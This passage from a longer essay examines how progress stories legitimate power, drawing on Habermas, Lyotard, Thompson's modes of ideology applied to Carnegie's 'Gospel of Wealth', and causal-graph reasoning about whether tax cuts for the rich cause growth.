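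Oraldi discusses at length Feenberg's objection that Habermas treats technology as neutral. If it were neutral, nobody could criticise a design for the interests built into it, and Noble's machinists could have complained only about how their managers behaved. Oraldi answers that Habermas confused technology with technical reasoning. Everybody may share an interest in controlling the environment, while particular groups still shape the devices used to do it. That seems right, and it means that a hidden decision may lie in the goal, where Habermas looked for it, or in the design, where Marcuse did.

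In *Jurgen Habermas a New Eclecticism*, Therborn notes that Habermas came to see domination as "distorted communication". This view leaves out domination that doesn't depend on misunderstanding, such as an employer's power to dismiss a worker who may understand him perfectly well.

### Why a state that steers the economy has more to explain

Five years later, in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas asked how long governments could rely on growth for their legitimacy. The book starts from nineteenth-century capitalism, in which the state mostly enforced contracts, kept order and supplied things like schools and transport. Employers and workers met in the market as buyers and sellers. Since each side seemed to get fair value, property didn't need a king or a church to justify it, and a slump looked like a natural disaster. The dominant class, he writes, "must convince itself that it no longer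 rules". He doubts that many workers were convinced, and thinks they obeyed mainly out of custom, fatalism and fear of repression.

By the middle of the twentieth century, governments were managing demand, subsidising industries, paying for research and supporting the unemployed. A slump now counted as a failure by ministers. The state was also openly deciding who would pay and who would benefit, so it had to justify its choices to the public. Capitalism had eroded older justifications, such as inherited authority, and nearly every adult could now vote.

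Habermas thinks governments coped by winning people's loyalty without inviting them to take part in decisions. Citizens voted every few years and otherwise attended to their careers, families and holidays, which he calls civil privatism. In return, the state had to supply money, leisure and security. If it fell short, the technocratic outlook gave it some protection, because people would blame constraints that nobody could change.

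He also sees why officials might prefer to hide their planning. If people recognise that a policy closed a shipyard, for example, they can ask the state for compensation, but they have nobody to ask if they think the world market closed it.

### Four crises and how they connect

*What Does a Crisis Mean Today?* (Habermas, 1973), a short version of the book, takes the word "crisis" from medicine, where it means the phase of an illness that decides whether the patient can recover. Habermas thinks that a capitalist society that hasn't fully overcome its tendency to crisis is at risk of at least one of four kinds of crisis.

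| Crisis | Where it starts | What runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | The economy | Goods and services |
| Rationality | The state, as manager of the economy | Decisions that work and fit together |
| Legitimation | The state, as something people must support | Loyalty from the public |
| Motivation | Culture, including families and schools | Reasons to work, compete and leave politics to others |

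Trying to prevent one crisis can bring on another. To ward off an economic crisis, a government has to tax and spend well enough to keep the economy growing. This is hard because business as a whole needs planning, while each firm insists on investing as it likes. Officials step in, then back off, and a rationality crisis threatens. Habermas concedes that this crisis may never arrive, because officials can bargain their way through and there is no clear point at which a muddling government has failed, as there is when a firm goes bankrupt.

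The government also has to make its taxes and spending look fair, and this becomes harder as the state grows. Habermas's best example is the school curriculum. Officials once just wrote down what schools traditionally taught. When they start to plan the curriculum, parents realise that it could be different and want to know why it isn't. Tradition no longer justifies it, and the government can't manufacture a new tradition, because "there is no administrative production of meaning". It can only offer more rewards. A legitimation crisis begins when people's demands grow faster than the government can pay for them, or when people want something that money, leisure and security can't provide. Economic growth alone might not satisfy them, since it would still follow private profit rather than what he calls generalisable interests, which everybody affected could agree on.

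But people might keep their demands modest, and Habermas admitted that they seemed to in the decades after the war. He therefore concluded that a legitimation crisis requires an underlying motivation crisis, in which families and schools stop producing people who are content with a career and a comfortable home. He thought that religious support for hard work was fading and that a good education no longer led reliably to a good job. He suggested testing the hypothesis on the student movement, pacifists and the women's movement, and also on hippies and "Jesus people", who had withdrawn from society instead of protesting.

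The theory is hard to test because rewards and good reasons can make up for each other. If the public stays calm, a follower of Habermas can say that the state had enough of one or the other, and if there are riots, that it ran out. To avoid this, someone would have to measure beforehand how much of each a society needs. Habermas recognised that this would be hard and described his argument as a sketch that couldn't replace empirical research.

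### When performance replaces the story

In 1979 the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard published *The Postmodern Condition*, a report on knowledge he had written for the Quebec government's universities council. He thought that science and the state had long relied on two grand narratives. In one, favored by French republicans, knowledge sets the people free, so a state that builds schools serves their freedom. In the other, which lay behind the University of Berlin, all branches of knowledge form a single whole, and a nation comes to understand itself by pursuing it. Lyotard defined the postmodern as "incredulity toward metanarratives", meaning that people no longer believe stories on this scale.

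In his account, performance has taken their place. Officials and investors judge research, teaching and government by how much output they get for a given input, and they ask whether a discovery is useful or will sell. He describes a circle in which wealthy institutions can prove more, because scientific proof requires instruments that cost money. What they prove raises productivity, which brings in money for more instruments, and power then seems right because it is effective.

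Habermas also worried about efficiency crowding out other reasons, but he hoped people could reach agreement through free discussion. Lyotard distrusted agreement, which he thought could silence people with something new to say. He wanted the public to have free access to computer databanks.

Lyotard offered little evidence that people had stopped believing in grand narratives, and he later called the book the worst he had written. *Modernity and the Idea of Progress* accepts that grand narratives of progress now seem unpopular but argues that this does not make every notion of progress irrelevant. Performance cannot justify decisions by itself either, because somebody has to decide what counts as output. A ministry that ranks universities by their graduates' salaries will favour different departments from one that counts discoveries, though both can say they only reward results.

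### Growth instead of a quarrel over shares

Some governments had successfully used this kind of justification much earlier. In a 1977 article, the historian Charles Maier called the American plan for Western Europe after the Second World War "the politics of productivity". American officials thought that workers and owners would have less reason to fight over their shares if output rose fast enough, and Maier wrote that they hoped to "adjourn class conflict for a consensus on growth". Under the Marshall Plan, the United States paid for thousands of European managers, engineers and trade unionists to tour American factories and learn how to produce more.

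In Habermas's terms, how to produce more steel is a technical question, while who should own the steelworks is a practical one. In 1945 many Europeans wanted to discuss ownership. In December 1946, about 72 per cent of voters in the German state of Hesse approved an article in their new constitution that would have put mining, steel, energy and railways into common ownership. The American military governor, Lucius Clay, kept the state from carrying it out in full. In this instance, the general turn towards productivity in these years can be traced to one person's decision.

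The promise of growth was mostly kept. According to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person in Western Europe rose by about 4 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, faster than ever before. Communist-led unions in France and Italy opposed the productivity drive as a way of getting more work out of people for the same pay, and in some factories they were partly right. But ordinary wages rose a great deal over the whole period. Anyone testing this progress story would have to accept its claims about growth and wages, and still ask why ownership had dropped out of the discussion.

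### Governments that live by results

One-party states and dictatorships have relied on growth even more heavily, since they can't point to a free election. Political scientists call it performance legitimacy when people regard a government as rightful because of what it delivers. In 1983 Indonesia's highest assembly gave President Suharto, a general who had taken power in the 1960s, the title "Father of Development". Indonesia had by then developed considerably under his government. In 1998, after a financial crisis, the economy shrank by about 13 per cent, and Suharto resigned that May amid riots and student protests.

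Such support may never have been a belief in his right to rule. People can support a government because it delivers good results, and stop when the results get worse. S. M. Lipset drew on this difference when he distinguished a government's effectiveness from its legitimacy. In the Depression of the 1930s, governments in Britain and the United States performed badly but their political systems survived, while in Germany and Austria democracy collapsed. A system that depends on results alone has no other source of support in a bad year, though Lipset thought that a long record of good results can gradually produce legitimacy.

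In *The Third Wave* (1991), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that authoritarian governments can also lose their justification by achieving what they promised. South Korea's economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year in 1987, when huge crowds forced the military-backed government to allow a free presidential election. Many of the protesters were middle-class people who had benefited from the growth.

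China is now the most debated case. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao has argued that its government rests on performance, which makes it unstable because the public can check concrete promises. Yet the government has lasted a long time, including through years of slower growth. It also appeals to national pride, controls the news and arrests opponents, so it is hard to tell how much of its support comes from results. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how well Chinese state media persuade people, though.

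### What became of the predictions

Habermas published his book in 1973, the year the long boom ended. Oil prices rose steeply from October, and Western governments soon faced high inflation and rising unemployment together.

He correctly predicted that economic trouble would show up in government budgets and that the public would blame the government for it. Conservatives saw this too. A 1975 report to the Trilateral Commission, a private group of politicians, business leaders and academics, warned that voters were asking for more than democracies could supply. His point about the curriculum has also held up, since what schools teach and who may marry have become regular political issues in many countries.

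His prediction about loyalty was less accurate. In American surveys, the share of people who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from about three quarters in 1964 to about a quarter in 1980. But the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal probably explain much of the fall, and few of the people who lost trust turned against the political system or private property.

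The motivation crisis mostly did not happen. Many of the radicals of 1968 took jobs, and employers learned to offer the freedom the protesters had asked for. Governments also did not collapse when they stopped delivering security. Margaret Thatcher won re-election in Britain in 1983 with about three million people out of work, helped by victory in the Falklands War and a divided opposition.

Habermas had seen that states might hide their planning, but he didn't foresee how far they would hand decisions to markets. The sociologist Greta Krippner studied how the US Federal Reserve fought inflation after 1979. The Fed announced that it would control the money supply and let the market set interest rates, which climbed close to 20 per cent. Krippner found that some officials liked this method partly because it let them avoid responsibility for the rates, even though they knew roughly what would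 happen.

Wolfgang Streeck, another German sociologist, argued in *Buying Time* (2013) that theorists like Habermas were wrong to expect workers and students to withdraw their support. In Streeck's account, business withdrew instead, by refusing to invest on the old terms, and governments then kept the public quiet with inflation, later with public debt and finally with easy private credit.

The closest match to the predicted collapse came in Eastern Europe in 1989. This fits part of the theory quite well, since a state that plans the whole economy can't blame the market for shortages. By then, according to Gilbert's *Jürgen Habermas* (2019), Habermas had been moving away from his early Marxism, and he largely abandoned the idea that crises pass upwards from one level to the next. He came to think that a crisis depends on whether the people in it see it as one and argue about it.

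### Finding the choice

In 1980 Thatcher told a Conservative conference that people accepted there was "no real alternative" to her economic policy. In 2005 Tony Blair told the Labour Party that debating globalisation was like debating "whether autumn should follow summer". Both were partly right, because a trading country can't set world prices. But governments had helped create these conditions by signing trade agreements, and Thatcher's own government had abolished Britain's controls on moving money abroad.

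The most likely mistake in a story of shared interest is about who benefits, such as taking the owners' benefit for everyone's. In a story of necessity, it is treating something avoidable as necessary, or the reverse. A listener should therefore ask who made the decisions that the story presents as unavoidable.

To test a claim of necessity, it helps to identify the goal first, because "we must" usually means "we must if we want something", and speakers tend to leave out the second half. The next step is to look for people in the same position who did something else. If other mills with the same machines and competitors close at night and stay in business, the machines don't require night work. If the equipment does impose the constraint, someone may have ordered that design and rejected another. The search may also find no one who did otherwise, as in 1974, when no importing country could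 choose cheap oil, although each government could still decide who would bear the cost.

American steel companies defended the twelve-hour shift as a technical necessity, which was only partly right. A blast furnace can't cool down every evening, so somebody has to work at night, but the companies chose to cover the day and night with two shifts of twelve hours rather than three of eight. In May 1923 an industry committee reported that switching to three shifts would take 60,000 more workers, whom the country couldn't spare, and raise costs by about 15 per cent. British steelworks had already switched in 1919. President Warren Harding pressed the American companies to change, and they began to do so in August.

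## Splitting a progress story into claims that can be checked

Andrew Carnegie was one of the steelmakers whose men worked twelve-hour shifts. His father, a Scottish handloom weaver, had lost his living to steam looms, and by 1889 Carnegie was one of the richest men in America. That June, in a *North American Review* essay called "Wealth" (now better known as *The Gospel of Wealth*), he argued that large-scale industry had made everyone better off, that it inevitably made a few men very rich, and that these men should spend their fortunes on the public before they died.

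Carnegie's essay is good to practise on because he wrote clearly, admitted some of the drawbacks, and gave reasons for part of what he believed. A reader can test it by going through it twice, first marking the devices that make the arrangement look rightful, then restating the whole essay as claims that somebody could check. The marks are useful mainly because they show where a reason may be missing.

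### Marking the devices

In *Ideology and Modern Culture* (1990), the sociologist John B. Thompson defines ideology as "meaning in the service of power". He means the words, images and actions that help maintain a lasting inequality of power between groups. He calls the general ways this happens modes, and he lists three strategies under legitimation, the mode that matters most for a progress story.

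Rationalisation means defending an arrangement with a chain of reasoning. Carnegie reasons that a large firm soon goes bankrupt if it makes no profit, that few men have the talent to run one, and that those few will earn more than they can sensibly spend. If he is right, anyone who wants large firms has to put up with large fortunes.

Universalisation means presenting an arrangement that serves some people's interests as if it served everyone's and were open to anybody able to succeed in it. Carnegie does this when he sets the labourer's right to "his hundred dollars in the savings bank" beside the millionaire's right to his millions. The same law protects both men, but it is worth far more to the millionaire.

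Narrativisation means putting the claim into a story about the past, so that the present belongs to a tradition worth keeping. In Carnegie's story, civilisation began on the day a hard-working man told his lazy companion that those who don't sow won't reap, and so separated "the drones from the bees". There is no record of this conversation, but a reader who accepts the story will think that civilisation began with private property and that anyone who questions private property is lazy.

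In an earlier article, *Ideology and the Critique of Domination II* (1984), Thompson observed that people who present a power as legitimate tend to do so by telling stories. Hilary Janks, who writes about teaching students to read critically, notes that Thompson's examples of such stories include novels, films and jokes as well as histories.

Thompson's other modes also appear in progress stories. Dissimulation means hiding or blurring a relation of power, often with a mild word, a figure of speech, or a term borrowed from something more respectable. Carnegie writes that competition forces employers into "the strictest economies", which he goes on to admit include low wages. Reification means presenting something historical as natural or permanent. Thompson looked for this in grammar, because passive verbs and nouns made from verbs let a writer leave out who acted. Carnegie writes that laws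 have "thrown" wealth into the hands of the few, without mentioning in that sentence that owners set the wages and kept what was left.

Thompson added unification and fragmentation in the 1990 book. Unification joins people under one identity, as Carnegie does when he speaks of what is good for "the race", by which he seems to mean humanity. Fragmentation divides people who might otherwise act together, or singles out an enemy. Carnegie singles out the socialist or anarchist, whom he accuses of attacking the foundation of civilisation.

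### Whom "we" covers and what nobody can help

Some mistakes are easier to find by looking at single words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fault of scope, in which people's social position leads them to mistake the particular for the general, or the reverse. It cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who opened a book on race with the saying that when white people say "justice", they mean "just us".

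A good first step is to replace each "we" in the story with the people it covers and see whether the sentence is still true. When Carnegie writes that "the price we pay" for industrial progress is great, "we" seems to be society. In the next sentence, he writes "We assemble thousands of operatives in the factory", where "we" means the employers. A little later, "we accept and welcome" great inequality and the concentration of business in a few hands. The operatives are presumably part of society, but Carnegie gives no sign that they had welcomed these conditions.

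The reverse fault is to treat something common to all people as peculiar to one group. Carnegie thinks that if Peter Cooper had paid higher wages instead of founding a free college in New York, the workers would have wasted much of the money on "the indulgence of appetite". He knew that rich people waste money too, since he condemns their extravagance and thinks large inheritances ruin their sons. But he advises the rich to live modestly and recommends a heavy tax at death for those who hoard, while he recommends that somebody else look after the money the workers would have received.

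A progress story makes a modal error when it treats something avoidable as necessary, or something necessary as avoidable. The words to look for are "law", "must", "impossible" and "inevitable". Carnegie uses all of them, and warns that it is "a waste of time to criticize the inevitable". Yet he also praises Pennsylvania for taking a tenth of most estates at death, and wants other governments to go much further. So by his own account, legislators can change who ends up with the wealth.

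The encyclopedia illustrates the reverse mistake with a campaign that blames crime on a few villains when high unemployment made some rise in crime almost certain. In a progress story, this mistake usually appears as undeserved credit, as when a president claims to have caused a boom that was under way in every neighbouring country. The encyclopedia also describes a fault of reflective endorsement, which concerns the causes of a belief, and a reader can't learn those from the text alone.

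### The futures that go missing

Marking words doesn't show how a vision spreads or what it pushes aside. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the place of science in politics, use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. They first developed the idea by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as a regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented the technology as a way to develop the nation.

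One of the two things the idea adds to Thompson's is attention to performance. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett 2026), which applies the idea to essays by the heads of AI companies, points out that a prediction has more authority when it comes from the head of the firm building the technology than from an anonymous blogger. So the reader should note who is speaking, where, and which institutions act on the vision. Carnegie went on to pay for more than 2,500 library buildings. He usually required the town to provide the site and promise a tenth of the cost every year for upkeep, so councils all over the country were soon using their own taxes to carry out his plan.

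The other addition is to ask what alternatives people at the time might have wanted. Barkett argues that once a vision is established, nobody has to refute its rivals, because they "simply do not appear". A steelworker in 1889 might have preferred an eight-hour day, which would have left him time to use the library.

This test is weaker than it seems. Anyone who describes one future leaves out nearly all the others, and a vision may crowd out its rivals because it is better. Barkett also deliberately sets aside whether the forecasts are accurate and asks how outsiders could challenge them. That is a fair question, but anyone deciding whether to believe Carnegie also needs to know whether he was right.

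### Five claims

A full defence of a power by its benefits comes to five claims:

1. An improvement occurs.
2. This arrangement causes it.
3. The public shares in it.
4. The improvement needs these people's authority.
5. No available alternative does as well.

A story can be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. Cloth production in a mill town may have risen, but because of a new railway rather than the mill. The mill may have caused the rise, but the owner kept the gains. Or the weavers may have gained too, but a hired manager could have run the mill just as well as the owner.

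The claim that the mill needs its owner can also be checked separately from the claim that the town needs that kind of mill. In 1854, members of the cooperative movement in Rochdale, in northern England, opened a cotton mill that shared its profits with the workers. It made money, so the alternative was available. But the mill soon needed more capital, and in 1862 the new shareholders voted to end the workers' share, which suggests the alternative was hard to sustain.

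Each claim in the restated story should name the people, the period and the comparison. "Progress lifts everyone" could become "labourers in Pittsburgh could buy more with a day's pay in 1889 than in 1870". If the writer has left out who did something, the reader should add it. "Wealth flows to the few" then becomes "Carnegie and his partners keep the profits of their mills", which is just as true and raises more questions.

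The restatement should also be one the teller would accept. Carnegie has to show only that the public needed people like him to run steelworks, not that nobody else could have done it. The alternatives have to be ones people could have adopted at the time, since no real arrangement does as well as an imaginary perfect one. Not everyone who describes progress makes all five claims. An engineer proud of a bridge needs only the first two. Someone who asks the public to accept his power because of its benefits needs roughly all five, although if an alternative turns out to be equally good, he can still reply that switching would be expensive.

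### Carnegie's essay, claim by claim

Carnegie gives reasons to think that life has improved and that the public shares in the improvement, but far fewer reasons to think that the public needs him.

He says explicitly that goods are better and cheaper than they were, and that the labourer has more comforts than the landlord had "a few generations ago". He offers no figures, but these are claims about prices and possessions, which a historian can check.

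Carnegie is vaguer about the cause. He mentions the inventions of a scientific age, then credits the law of competition, and later the accumulation of wealth by people with ability and energy. These are different causes, and only the last requires large fortunes. He also describes the old household workshop, where masters lived much like their apprentices and made crude, expensive goods. Factories replaced the workshops, inequality grew, and goods became cheap. Carnegie mostly leaves the reader to conclude that goods could not have become cheap without the inequality.

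In Carnegie's account, the public shares in progress through cheap goods now and gifts later. He admits that employers squeeze wages and that employers and workers have come to distrust each other, but he simply asserts that the advantages are greater. He also thinks that spending a fortune on public institutions does the poor more good than paying it out in small sums. "Even the poorest can be made to see this", he writes, though he seems not to have asked them. Some workers disagreed. *The Gospel According to Andrew*, an introduction to the essay on the teaching site History Matters, quotes trade unionists in Pennsylvania who protested against his gift of a library to the city of New Castle. They said it had been built with the "sweat and blood of thousands of workers".

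The claim about authority has two parts, because Carnegie wants men like himself to run industry and also to decide how to spend the proceeds. He supports the first part by saying that the rarity of their talent is "proved by the fact that it invariably secures for its possessor enormous rewards". This proves little, since a monopoly or a lucky mineral find can also bring them. He offers hardly any argument for the second part. He says that using a fortune well takes as much ability as making one, but not that it takes the same ability, and a man may be very good at making rails and have poor judgement about what a town needs.

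Instead of an argument, Carnegie offers a figure of speech. The rich man is to be the "agent and trustee for his poorer brethren", and Carnegie ends by promising that this trustee will manage the community's wealth "far better than it did, or would have done, of itself". The beneficiaries of a real trust can sue to enforce the trustee's duties, but Carnegie's trustee decides for himself what would benefit the community and answers only to public opinion. A reader who had marked "trustee" as a figure of speech on the first reading would know to look here for the missing argument.

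Carnegie argues against only the most drastic alternative, communism. He says that humanity has already tried it and that bringing it back would mean changing human nature. About all other alternatives he writes, "Of the effect of any new substitutes proposed we cannot be sure." That is true, but it doesn't show that they would be worse. He then says that if his readers accept the system, the only question left is how to use the fortunes it produces. He mentions higher wages only as one way that Cooper might have given his money away, and he doesn't mention shorter hours.

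### How the reading goes wrong

A progress story can use these devices and still be true. The most common mistake is to stop after marking them and think that the story has been refuted. For example, "Smallpox was eradicated" is a passive sentence that leaves out everyone who did the work, and health officials tell the story with a terrible past, a happy ending and a benefit to all humanity. Their story is still true, as the World Health Organization announced the eradication in 1980 and nobody has caught the disease naturally since.

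Thompson did not think his modes showed anything to be false. As Lopes explains in *Ideologia e cultura na obra de John B. Thompson*, he treated error and illusion as things that may or may not accompany ideology. He also thought that no text is ideological in itself, because the same talk of human rights can support a government in one setting and undermine it in another. In 1984 he warned that showing how words sustain a relation of power does not show that the relation is unjust. The critics also use the same devices, since "sweat and blood" and "trustee" are both figures of speech.

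Readers also find what they expect to find. Thompson describes an experiment from the 1970s in which the French linguist Michel Pêcheux and his associates gave an extract from a report on economic planning to two groups of young technicians with similar backgrounds. They told one group that left-wing militants had written it and the other that it came from supporters of the centre-right president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. (The author was a socialist, Sicco Mansholt.) Each technician then wrote a short summary. Those who thought the text came from the right tended to write about what "the government" or "the state" would do, while the others wrote that "it is necessary" or "one must". Pêcheux took this as a sign that the phrase "radical reforms" had meant different things to the two groups. His interpretation is open to argument, as Thompson says, but the experiment suggests giving a few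 paragraphs of a rich man's essay to someone who doesn't know who wrote them before deciding what the essay claims.

Every writer leaves things out. To tell ordinary simplification from concealment, it helps to ask whether an omitted fact would change the assessment of any of the five claims. Carnegie doesn't explain how a converter turns iron into steel, but that doesn't affect the claims. He also doesn't mention that a tariff of 17 dollars a ton protected American makers of steel rails from British competition. That omission matters because Congress had helped set the terms of his "law of competition".

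But an omission can matter even if the teller wasn't trying to hide anything. The presidential election of 1888 had been fought largely over the tariff, so readers of the *North American Review* would already have known about it. Concealment is more likely when the teller certainly knew the fact and the audience couldn't easily have known it.

His silence about trade unions looks worse. In 1886 Carnegie had written in another magazine that workers' right to form unions was as sacred as manufacturers' right to confer with one another. In 1888 he shut his steelworks at Braddock, near Pittsburgh, for several months and reopened it without a union. He also moved the men from eight-hour shifts back to twelve-hour ones. He said that he couldn't afford three shifts while his competitors ran two, which is some evidence for his law of competition, though the works had managed with three for years.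 His 1889 essay mentions none of this. He could fairly have answered that his subject was how to spend a fortune, but the essay also discusses for several pages how men make one.

How someone telling a progress story treats questions often reveals more than what he leaves out. Carnegie writes that objections to the foundations of society "are not in order", which is a bad sign, but in practice he tolerated them. When British clergymen criticised his views in a London monthly in 1890, he wrote a reply for the same magazine. King Leopold was less open to questions about the Congo. In August 1908, shortly before Belgium took the territory over from him, his staff spent eight days burning its records.

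## Testing whether the power caused the progress

A minister who cuts factory owners' taxes in the middle of a boom can probably point to high growth afterwards. The cut may have helped, but growth might have been high anyway, and to work out what the cut added, we have to work out how much growth there would have been without it. Every progress story has this problem, since nobody can rerun the nineteenth century with different people owning the mills.

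### A hundred years of tax cuts

Suppose a country has records for 50 boom years and 50 slump years. Its governments like to cut owners' taxes when the treasury is full, so they have done it in 40 of the boom years and 10 of the slump years. The cuts have no effect on growth, which is high in 80 per cent of boom years and 20 per cent of slump years whether or not taxes are cut.

A politician who wants another cut goes through the records and counts the years of high growth.

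| | Years with a cut | Years without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Slump | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All years | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

He announces that high growth is more than twice as likely when the government cuts taxes. That matches the bottom row, but the 36-point gap there comes entirely from the booms. Booms made up 80 per cent of the years with a tax cut and 20 per cent of the years without one, a difference of 60 points. A boom also raises the chance of high growth by 60 points, so the difference in booms produces a gap of 60 per cent of 60, or 36 points. If governments had cut taxes as often in slumps as in booms, there would be no gap.

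The politician went wrong by leaving the boom out of his story. If he compares boom years with boom years and slump years with slump years, the effect disappears.

The same mistake can make a useful policy look harmful. Suppose that tax cuts do raise the chance of high growth by 10 points, but that governments use them mainly as a remedy for slumps, cutting taxes in 40 slump years and 10 boom years. High growth then follows 42 per cent of the cuts and 68 per cent of the years without one. An opponent of tax cuts could quote these figures in good faith and make the same mistake as the politician.

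### Drawing the story as arrows

Researchers often draw a causal claim as a directed graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The politician's graph has one arrow, from tax cuts to growth. The correct graph has two arrows, one from booms to tax cuts and one from booms to growth, and no arrow between tax cuts and growth.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) uses such graphs to explain how observing differs from intervening. A person who only observes finds that tax cuts and growth go together. Someone who intervenes sets the tax rate himself, so booms no longer influence it, and the arrow from booms to tax cuts disappears. Sometimes researchers can use a random event instead of intervening themselves. The American draft lottery picked men for military service at random, so economists could compare them with the men who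 weren't picked. If the imaginary country drew lots each year to decide on a tax cut, high growth would follow about half the time, whether or not taxes were cut.

The politician could still reasonably reply that tax cuts cause booms. His graph would then run from tax cuts to booms and from booms to growth, and it would fit the hundred years of data exactly as well as the correct one. In both graphs, once we know whether a year was a boom, its tax policy gives us no further information about growth. But if the politician is right, tax cuts caused the whole 36-point difference, and comparing boom years only with boom years would hide that effect. Graphs like these are called Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same correlations but can imply different results when somebody intervenes, for example by cutting taxes.

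So the table alone can't settle the argument. It would help to know whether the booms usually began before the cuts, and even more to find cuts that governments made for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a court ruling.

Ambuehl and colleagues also describe a theory in which a populist party keeps making the politician's first mistake. Its leaders ignore some of the causes of good results, so while another party governs, they overrate the few policies they care about. Their supporters turn out to vote because the leaders are confident, and the party wins. In office, the leaders see what those policies do by themselves, their confidence falls, and the other party returns to power.

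### A false story made of true facts

In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) treat political stories as graphs of this kind. A narrative links a policy to an outcome, usually through an intermediate step. The public estimates the strength of each link from real correlations, then combines the links to predict what the policy will do.

The 2018 version of Eliaz and Spiegler's article gives the example of a politician who says that tariffs will reduce imports from China and so save factory jobs. Imports may be lower when tariffs are high, and jobs more plentiful when imports are low. But if new technology is behind the link between imports and jobs, tariffs won't save any. Eliaz and Spiegler call this a "lever" narrative, because imports appear as something the government can pull on. The politician's error comes from leaving out technology, whereas the error in their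 model comes from adding a variable. The policy in the model has no effect on the outcome, and a direct comparison of the two would show this.

Suppose that tax cuts and high growth each happen in half of all years, independently of each other, and that large new factories open in every year that has both and in no other year. A minister can truthfully say that new factories open only when taxes are cut, and that growth is high whenever they open. Someone who joins these facts into a chain will reason that half of all tax cuts bring new factories, which make high growth certain, and that growth is high in a third of the years without new factories. He will therefore expect high growth after two thirds of tax cuts and in a third of the years without one, although the correct figure is half in both cases.

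In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) gave people data with exactly this pattern, using colours and symbols so that opinions about taxes couldn't interfere. Counting the rows would have given the right answer. Many participants followed a chain story instead, some even when the action it recommended made the good outcome half as likely. Charles and Kendall also asked people who had been given no story to write advice for later participants. Roughly half of the advice described causes that weren't there, and people who received a false chain went on to make the same mistakes. A false progress story can therefore start without anyone meaning to deceive.

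### The most hopeful story or the best fit

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people who hear several competing narratives choose the combination of narrative and policy that leads them to expect the best outcome. A single voter has almost no influence over policy, so a comforting mistake does him very little harm.

As a result, opposite stories can coexist. Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate this with masks in the COVID-19 pandemic. When nearly everyone wears a mask and there are few cases, the story that masks do nothing becomes attractive, because it implies that people could stop wearing them and cases would stay low. The story that masks work is more attractive when few people wear them and there are many cases, because it implies that wearing them would reduce cases.

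Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume instead that people prefer the story that best explains what has already happened. Even this preference can favour a false story. A country's growth may depend a good deal on luck, but luck explains no particular year very well, while a storyteller with hindsight can find a reason for every good year. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that the better a story fits the past, the less it changes people's minds, because events that seem to have been predictable all along don't teach them much.

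The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. In Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment, *Choice with Competing Models* (2025), participants chose between two advisers with different theories of how an investment worked, and could look up the data themselves. About three fifths consistently rejected theories that the data contradicted. Most of those who couldn't tell which theory was wrong chose the option with the better worst case. When the researchers withheld the data, a third chose the most hopeful promise, but this fell to a tenth when the researchers presented the payoffs differently. The participants had their own money at stake, though, which voters mostly don't. Another study found that Eliaz and Spiegler's model could account for how Americans' beliefs about COVID precautions changed.

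A story of progress isn't shown to be true by being hopeful or by fitting the known facts. Someone who explains growth figures after seeing them deserves little credit. A better test is to ask him to predict what will happen next, or to apply his explanation to a country he hasn't studied.

### Thirty real tax cuts

Politicians still defend tax cuts for the rich much as early factory owners defended their profits, by saying owners will invest the money and everyone will gain. In 2017 Donald Trump promised his tax cuts would be "rocket fuel" for the American economy, a phrase that appears in LSE's *Tax cuts for the wealthy only benefit the rich*.

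In *The Economic Consequences of Major Tax Cuts for the Rich* (2022), the political economists David Hope and Julian Limberg tested the argument on 18 rich countries between 1965 and 2015. Governments can lower one tax on the rich while raising another, so Hope and Limberg combined seven measures, including tax rates on top incomes, company profits and inheritances, into one index. They counted a year as a major cut if the index fell by at least two standard deviations. This gave them 30 major cuts, with at least one in every country except France and Switzerland.

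They then compared each country that made a cut with countries that didn't make one that year but had similar histories over the previous five years, including their earlier tax cuts, government debt and openness to trade. Hope and Limberg measured how much each group changed after the cut, and checked whether the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand. This check addresses the problem in the hundred-year example. If governments had been cutting taxes because a boom was already under way, their economies should have been growing faster than the others before the cut, and Hope and Limberg found no sign of this.

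Five years after a major tax cut, the richest 1 per cent's share of national income was more than 0.7 percentage points larger than it would otherwise have been. This is income before tax, so the rise isn't simply the tax saving. The effect on income per person was close to zero. Unemployment seemed to fall at first and then returned to about where it would have been, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

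This is evidence against the story, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a small benefit, and five years may be too short for some investments to pay off. Hope and Limberg also accept that good and bad effects might have cancelled each other out.

*Changes to the Tax Base Matter*, by Watson, Durante and Muresianu, makes a more specific objection, which is that the study groups very different reforms together. They wrote it for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes. The American tax acts of 1981 and 1986 both lowered the top rate, but the first let firms deduct the cost of new machinery faster, while the second slowed those deductions and abolished a tax credit for investment. According to the foundation's own model, the 1981 act raised growth and the 1986 act reduced it, so an average of the two could hide both effects. The objection is fair, but the model assumes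 that such incentives matter, so its results are not independent evidence that they do. The objection also changes the story a little, from leaving owners with more money to rewarding them for buying machines.

Some earlier comparisons between countries found that higher top tax rates slow growth, but Hope and Limberg attribute those findings to weaker methods. The results of Karel Mertens and José Luis Montiel Olea (2018) are harder to dismiss because they used American tax changes that were not responses to the state of the economy. They estimated that a tax cut for the top 1 per cent alone would raise output in the short run, along with some other people's incomes, but would also increase inequality. But Owen Zidar (2019) compared American states and found that tax cuts for the top 10 per cent did little to raise employment.

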